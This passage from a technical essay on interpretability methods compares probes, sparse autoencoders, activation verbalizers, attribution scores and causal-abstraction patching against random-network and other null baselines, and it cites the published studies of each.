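Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50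 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This control is more informative here than labels drawn at random for every example, because it would expose a probe that had learned only position, the most likely shortcut.

### Single-token latents in a shuffled transformer

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to memorize, but it can learn regularities in the text that the network merely passes along. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular. They studied a one-layer transformer, focusing on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. To make a null model, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement.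 They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled network's activations.

Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code. Bricken and colleagues could not describe these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the original network's activations a richer structure than the text alone could provide.

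They reached this conclusion by looking through the latents, which they published so that readers could do the same. Their main numerical comparison used a different baseline, the network's own neurons. A blinded rater gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 and the median range of a latent's activity a score of 12. This shows that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but latents from a random network might also be easier to interpret than that network's neurons.

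Bricken and colleagues also made an argument that did not depend on the null model. The autoencoder learns only from the activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. If a latent is active on DNA sequences, and switching it off makes the network worse at predicting the next part of a sequence, then the text alone can't explain the match between the latent and DNA, because the network must be using the latent's direction in some way.

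### Randomized Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-network control with numerical scores and much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
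- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matching weights at the output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

The noise version is a control for the scoring procedure. Because a token no longer has a consistent vector, the activations should not correspond to the text, and descriptions of the latents should predict no better than chance.

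For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter language model describe each one. Given passages with certain tokens marked, the same model then judged, from the description alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. The auto-interpretability scores were similar for the trained and randomized models, and much closer to each other than to those of the noise control. This held across model sizes and layers. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations also looked broadly similar, except for the noise control.

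A further measure did separate them. Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

is zero for a latent that responds only to "nature" and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models it tended to stay low, because their latents responded to one token or a few. High entropy is not a sign of learning by itself, since it was consistently high for the noise control too.

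These results agree with what Bricken and colleagues saw in their shuffled transformer. A latent that responds to a single token is among the easiest to describe, so it can get a high auto-interpretability score without revealing anything about what the network has learned. The average score did not show the difference that people had noticed by reading through the latents.

Part of the explanation is that random weights preserve a good deal of the input's structure. Suppose that the input $x$ is a sum of a few active features $z$, each with its own direction in a matrix $D$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives

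$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same few features are active in $Wx$ as in $x$, and only their directions differ, so a sparse autoencoder can be used to look for them in either. Even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector, which is enough to produce single-token latents. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with ReLUs may also make this sparse structure more pronounced. They leave open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

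*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title shifts the criticism from the autoencoders to the metrics, and the new abstract limits the finding to "many settings". This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the entropy measure shows that autoencoders learn different latents from trained networks than from random ones. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly narrowed their claim between their workshop paper and the full paper.

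Karvonen, Wright and colleagues had obtained a contrary result in 2024, which Heap and colleagues discuss. They studied transformers trained on records of board games such as chess, where researchers know in advance which properties to look for, like a knight on F3. Autoencoders trained on these networks recovered such properties much better than those trained on random networks. A network has to compute where each piece stands from the list of moves, and one with random weights has not learned to do so. The two results are compatible because a random network can match a trained one when latents can score well by tracking the input, but not when the test requires something that only a trained network computes.

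### Features that are known in advance

Known features also allow a direct test of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. They compared each true direction with its nearest latent by cosine similarity and looked for values above 0.8. That threshold is demanding, since the nearest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

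They tested four current designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is guessing the average activation every time. But these three designs recovered almost none of the features, and BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9 percent.

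In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about six of every hundred inputs and others in only a few per million. All four designs now explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. The training objective favors common features because a feature that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error.

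TopK's success in the first version shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues regard its advantage as specific to the simplified setting, since it did not carry over to their experiments on a real language model. TopK also recovered features best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, which real networks probably have too. In either case, good reconstruction is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

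### Random dictionaries on a trained model

For a real language model, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore introduced another kind of null model, in which the language model keeps its trained weights and part of the autoencoder is random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the activations. They trained three restricted versions:

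- The **frozen decoder** keeps the random directions it started with, while the encoder learns.
- The **frozen encoder** keeps random weights for deciding when latents are active, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The **softly frozen decoder** may adjust its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

In their abstract, they report that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The next table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

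| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The softly frozen decoder produced the close match in editing and the best reconstruction among the baselines. The headline probing figure of 0.69 comes from the fully frozen decoder. With JumpReLU autoencoders, the fully frozen versions explained somewhat more of the variance, but still only about 0.6, compared with 0.85 for the trained one.

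Probing in this table means predicting a property, such as the topic of a news story, from the one or five latents that best indicate it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. With five latents, the trained autoencoder scored 0.349 above chance and the softly frozen one 0.223, so the restriction removed more than a third of the advantage over chance.

The editing test comes from a benchmark called RAVEL. A researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored only slightly higher. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders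 scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The baselines came close to them on those layers mainly because hardly any version could edit the intended fact without changing others.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested these differences for significance. Across the three layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three training runs per version, the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. Overall, training usually helped, but often by so little that a high score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful latents.

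Which part of the autoencoder is random also matters, because auto-interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines still train the encoder, so their good results on these two measures are not results for random latents. The frozen encoder is the stricter control here. It scored 0.638 in single-latent probing, and about 30 percent of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, while the average score for the fully trained autoencoder was 0.90. These results are still better than one might expect from random weights, partly because the underlying language model is trained, and among 73,728 random combinations of its activations, a few will track almost any broad topic.

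### How much a softly frozen decoder can learn

Reconstruction and editing do use the decoder's directions, so the softly frozen version is the important case for them. Korznikov and colleagues chose it after looking at an autoencoder trained without freezing. After 5 percent of the training steps, its decoder was still close to its random start, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training. They suspected that autoencoders reduce their error through tiny adjustments rather than by discovering new directions.

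A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for more than tiny adjustments, however. Let $w$ be a latent's random starting direction and $t$ a target feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The autoencoder can move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,t.$$

This vector also has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the random start is $d \cdot w = 0.8$, as the rule requires, and its cosine with the target is $d \cdot t = 0.6$. The latent has turned by 37 degrees. The activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Almost any target is therefore nearly perpendicular to almost any starting direction, so every latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target.

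Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than one in $10^{315}$. They take this as formal evidence that the softly frozen decoder succeeds without learning meaningful directions. But the calculation only rules out an exact match between a latent and the feature. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature would fall below the recovery threshold in their synthetic test, but that similarity is about 30 times the typical value for random directions, and the latent could be quite useful for reconstruction and editing.

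Their own tests with stricter limits suggest that this learned part matters. If a decoder vector must keep a cosine of at least $\tau$ with its random start, its cosine with a target at right angles to that start can be at most $\sqrt{1 - \tau^2}$. The last row of this table is for a decoder that can't move at all.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest cosine with target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
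|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The frozen decoder in the earlier table did better at reconstruction because its random directions followed the overall spread of the real activations. Here they are uniformly random, like the starting directions in the other rows.)

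Explained variance and editing scores both fall as the decoder is allowed to learn less, and they fall most when it can no longer learn at all. Probing scores hardly change, as expected for a measure that depends on the encoder. The autoencoder with the softly frozen decoder is therefore partly trained, and its good editing score is not evidence that random directions work equally well.

The broader criticism of the scores holds despite this objection. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the training several times, and interpreting the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring a pass or a failure.

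### Scores that stay flat while the latents change

Later experiments support the view that standard scores reveal little about which latents an autoencoder has learned. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of freezing weights, comparing autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the full versions on reconstruction and single-latent probing. Auto-interpretability scores did not improve steadily with more data and were sometimes higher with less.

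The latents changed far more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token version. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of the latents had a close match after 5 million tokens, compared with 29 percent after 50 million. This difference may not matter to a researcher who wants to reconstruct activations with little compute, but it is a serious problem for one who wants to claim that a particular latent is a feature of the model, because another autoencoder with similar scores may not contain that latent.

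Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, cite the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues among the reasons not to rely on reconstruction, and test whether latents stay active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. In TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, they raised the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128. Reconstruction, the usual score, improved, but the chance that a rarely active latent stayed active after the rewording fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Many of these latents were barely in the active set, so a slight change in the activations was enough for another latent to replace them. Some latents may legitimately track wording, so dropping out is not always a fault.

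### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools use a second language model, the verbalizer, instead of a dictionary of latents to describe an activation in words. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into the verbalizer as it runs on a prompt that asks about the activation. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. These tools have the same weakness as a powerful probe, which can learn the answers during its training, but the weakness is more severe because a verbalizer may already contain the answers before it is given any activations.

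Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran several controls for this. Earlier studies had tested verbalizers with questions such as which currency a country uses, after the target model had processed the country's name. In the first control, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer's underlying model the original text and the question, but no activations. On six kinds of question, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.64 from the text alone, the same as LIT and well above the 0.38 of Patchscopes. A second model, Ministral, scored 0.68 from the text alone, compared with 0.61 for LIT. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether a verbalizer reads anything from the activations beyond the text that produced them.

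They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations for every token, this method also averaged 0.64 for Llama. The activations evidently preserve the text well enough for a verbalizer to recover the question's subject and then answer from general knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and similar attributes, and trained only the target model on their biographies. In the first version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes their name suggests, and LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model. LIT's accuracy fell to 3 percent, and the verbalizers' answers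 from this model's activations matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones it had learned. In a third version, with invented names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero throughout.

The second version is close to a label randomization test. The target model had learned different facts, but the descriptions still followed the verbalizer's existing associations. Adebayo and colleagues had similarly found that guided backpropagation still outlined most of a handwritten digit on a network trained with random labels.

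Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, using a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people and a target model that had not. This target is a null model in the strict sense, since it contains no facts about these people. A faithful tool should have scored near zero, but Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LIT 0.27 over the six attributes. The averages were about the same, 0.35 and 0.24, when both models had learned about the invented people.

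That comparison has limited power, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers and guessing would sometimes succeed. Patchscopes also has many chances on each question, since it is scored as correct if the answer appears in the output for any layer of the verbalizer. A simple probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to read by any method. The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions. Li and colleagues do not conclude that verbalizers are useless, and they suggest testing them on questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. If the verbalizer's answer changes to the target's when it receives the target's activations, general knowledge can't explain the change.

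## Proofs and interventions: when an explanation fits any network

Gradients, probes and sparse autoencoders all read something from a network without changing what it does. Mechanistic researchers can reply that their strongest evidence comes from interventions such as activation patching, which changes the computation and records the result. A picture of edges, or a probe that has learned the task by itself, should not pass such a test. Work published since 2022 shows to what extent this is true, starting with a theorem about attribution methods that don't intervene.

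### An impossibility theorem for attribution

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attribution scores alone are enough to tell how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Their co-author Been Kim had also worked on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

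Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly answers "raise", and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly answers "lower", each for the least favourable model. However the user interprets the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

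The proof assumes that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black picture does for most photographs. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

A model with one feature $t$ shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

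$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,t & t \le 0.8 \\ 2 - t & t > 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad k(t) = \begin{cases} 1 - t/4 & t \le 0.8 \\ t & t > 0.8 \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each, even though $f$ rises near the input and $g$ falls. The third model, $k$, is identical to $f$ near the input but gets a score of 0, because its output is 1 at both the baseline and the input. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a model can use the feature and still get a score of 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that pairs like $f$ and $g$ exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

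Each of these scores correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input, and is misleading only when a user takes it as a prediction about nearby changes. The gradient, which is 1, $-1$ and 1 for the three models, does predict the effect of nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes, but this guarantee does not cover larger ones.

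The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They determined the correct answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. However, each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so the results provide little evidence about the regions that people usually look at in a heat map.

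*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues can guarantee the method of changing the input and running the model many times. In their example, a user wants to know whether ten watermark pixels affect a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5 percent change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1 percent, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network.

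### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

A successful patch shows that an activation can affect the output. Researchers usually want to claim that the activation also stands for a particular variable in an algorithm the network carries out. **Causal abstraction** makes this claim precise. Under its definition, a network implements a simpler algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects.

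Consider a task with four objects. The answer is "yes" if the two pairs are alike in one respect, that is, if both contain equal objects or both contain different ones:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big].$$

One algorithm first computes whether the left pair is equal, stores the result, and then does the rest. Another stores a copy of $x_1$ and does everything else in one final step. Both give the same output on every ordinary input, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

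Take the base input (A, A, B, C), for which the answer is "no", and the source input (D, D, F, F). If the stored variable is the equality of the left pair, copying it from the source changes nothing, because the left pair is equal in both inputs. The answer stays "no". If the stored variable is $x_1$, the copy turns the base input into (D, A, B, C). Now both pairs are unequal and the answer becomes "yes". A researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks which prediction comes true. **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of $n$ such swaps for which the network agrees with the algorithm:

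$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } i = \text{algorithm's output after swap } i\big].$$

The researcher also has to find where the network stores the variable, which may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, uses an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, to translate the activations into new coordinates. It copies some of those coordinates from the source run to the base run and translates back:

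$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

Suppose two neurons hold $a + b$ and $a - b$. Neither holds $a$ alone, but their sum is $2a$, so rotating the activations by 45 degrees puts $a$ and $b$ on separate coordinates. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ in the base run, the neurons are $(3, -1)$. With $a = 5$ and $b = 0$ in the source run, they are $(5, 5)$. Replacing the base run's coordinate for $a$ with the source run's and rotating back gives $(7, 3)$, the same values the network would have computed for $a = 5$ and $b = 2$.

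The search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains $\phi$ on many swaps to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. As with training a probe, this raises the question of how much of the success comes from the network and how much from the part the researcher trained.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

Geiger and colleagues restricted $\phi$ to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

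- The inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof is easiest to follow for one variable in one layer. Because different inputs give different activations, $\phi$ can assign each activation a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. There are more than enough real numbers for this. One coordinate represents the algorithm's variable, and the others stay fixed when that coordinate is swapped.

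A swap between two different inputs produces a mixed code, with one coordinate from the source and the rest from the base. No ordinary input has this code, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined to map it to any activation. The mixed code identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after the swap. The proof maps the code to an activation for which the network gives that output. Such an activation exists by the third condition, and there are enough of them for each code to have its own. Unmixed codes map back to their original activations, where the network already gives the right answer because it solves the task. Repeating the construction layer by layer covers larger algorithms.

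The map in this proof is a huge lookup table. It calculates the algorithm's answer and then puts the network into a state that produces that answer, whatever the network does internally. A rotation is too constrained to do this, so the theorem does not apply to rotations or other linear maps. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training can find the lookup table, or that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

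### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover random networks. Sutter and colleagues tested those by experiment, using reversible neural networks as flexible alignment maps.

The first task was to compare two pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With a linear map, accuracy for the variable representing whether the left pair's objects were equal fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the variable is easiest to find in earlier layers. With a flexible map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variable was. The most flexible map still reached over 80 percent accuracy on a network with random weights.

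The exception was the algorithm that stores a copy of $x_1$, for which accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network does keep the information, and suspect that their maps were too small to use it. Even if a perfect map exists in theory, it may not be possible to find it in practice.

The second task was indirect object identification. A model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and then has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size. The algorithm could also be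 aligned with the two smallest models after full training, even though they never learned the task.

These results repeat the pattern of the parameter randomization test, as auto-interpretability scores did for sparse autoencoders. Others had seen milder forms of the problem. Sutter and colleagues note that Geiger's group and a later benchmark by Arora and colleagues had reported above-chance results on random models, and that Arora and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to address such results.

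The flexibility a map needs does reflect the model's training to some extent. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself.

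The flexible maps also failed when the training and test sentences shared no names. Accuracy on the test sentences was low because the maps had learned something about particular names instead of the general rule in the algorithm. This check is easy to run, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether networks store their variables along straight lines. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to make that decision. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form, while a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there.

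### Patching along a single direction

Even a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that change an activation only along a direction $v$ of length 1. If $h$ is the activation in the base run and $h'$ the activation in the source run, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v.$$

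Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden units, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The third unit passes $x$ to the output. The first unit also contains $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the other two units, gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and the same output, $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant unit, which raises the output from 1 to 5. The output alone therefore doesn't distinguish this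 direction from the third unit, although the network never uses this direction to pass on the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, again with indirect object identification. Earlier work had traced the behaviour to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal the position of the repeated name, and to later heads that use this signal. The feed-forward block in layer 8, which has 3,072 hidden units, had seemed to contribute almost nothing. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this block have no effect on its output.

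They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this block and one in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value above 100 means the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended result.

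| Patch | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output on its own eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with a stronger effect than before. This experiment is close to a parameter randomization test for patching, and they cite the 2018 saliency paper as an earlier case of an interpretability illusion.

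The illusion also occurs when models recall facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the directions or patched the whole block. They connect this to why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one layer's weights, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. They showed that ROME edits resemble patches along one direction, so an edit can succeed by opening a dormant path, and its success is not evidence that the layer held the fact.

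### A dispute about what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real features of how the network distributes information. Geiger, whose method was at issue, later co-authored the conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

Their first argument is that the test for illusions would reject good explanations. In the copying network, the output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of the third unit that lies along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so even the third unit would be an illusion by this test.

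The calculation depends on a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length makes the patch move the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. But the rescaled test doesn't detect the misleading direction either, because the output of this network depends on only one direction. The connected part of any other direction is a multiple of that one, so both candidates pass. The copying network is too small to show whether the test works.

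The argument's general point is sound. Activations vary in many directions that do not affect the next layer, and a faithful direction may well include some of that variation. A disconnected part therefore justifies suspicion but does not prove an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Their own studies routinely find much higher rates, such as about 85 percent for a reasoning task in the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had defended the result by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection is weaker against the experiments with facts, where the patches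 did change the answer.

In the copying network, the three perpendicular directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output for an input $x$. Wu and colleagues point out that the network can therefore be described as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that calling one direction faithful and the other illusory is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles. They argue that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a feed-forward block and the residual stream. The boundaries between components then give a reason to prefer one description, but that reason comes from the architecture rather than the outcome of the patch.

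This is a problem of **identifiability**, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation or fits several equally well. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Some of the same researchers later proposed treating explanations as statistical estimates in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

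Circuits can have the same problem. Two circuits with no unit in common can both pass the usual test, which is whether the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Suppose two units each become 1 when a name is repeated, and the network responds whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. A researcher could keep only the first unit, or only the second, and the behaviour would remain.

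### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use, even without relying on disconnected directions. They start from a false grammar rule, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, but it may well have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

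In a hypothetical network, the first coordinate of an activation represents gender and the second controls the verb, which is plural whenever the second coordinate is positive. Sentences about a man are at $(-2, -1)$ and sentences about a woman at $(2, -1)$, so both get a singular verb. The two activations differ by 4 in the first coordinate, so patching the man's sentence with the woman's along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds 2 to each coordinate of the man's activation. This moves it to $(0, 1)$ and makes the verb plural. The reverse patch moves the woman's activation to $(0, -3)$, and the verb stays singular. Both results are exactly what the false rule predicts.

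A rotation is enough here because the two genders are far apart. If they were at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the same patch would reach only $(0, -0.5)$ and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can also stretch the activations, which makes up for the smaller gap. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another changes the output, and the groups are compact enough relative to their distance from the point where the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

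They call the result a parasite feature and found one in Pythia-1B for the false grammar rule. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. Nobody is likely to believe this particular explanation, and the model's ordinary output contradicts it, since the model doesn't use plural verbs for women.

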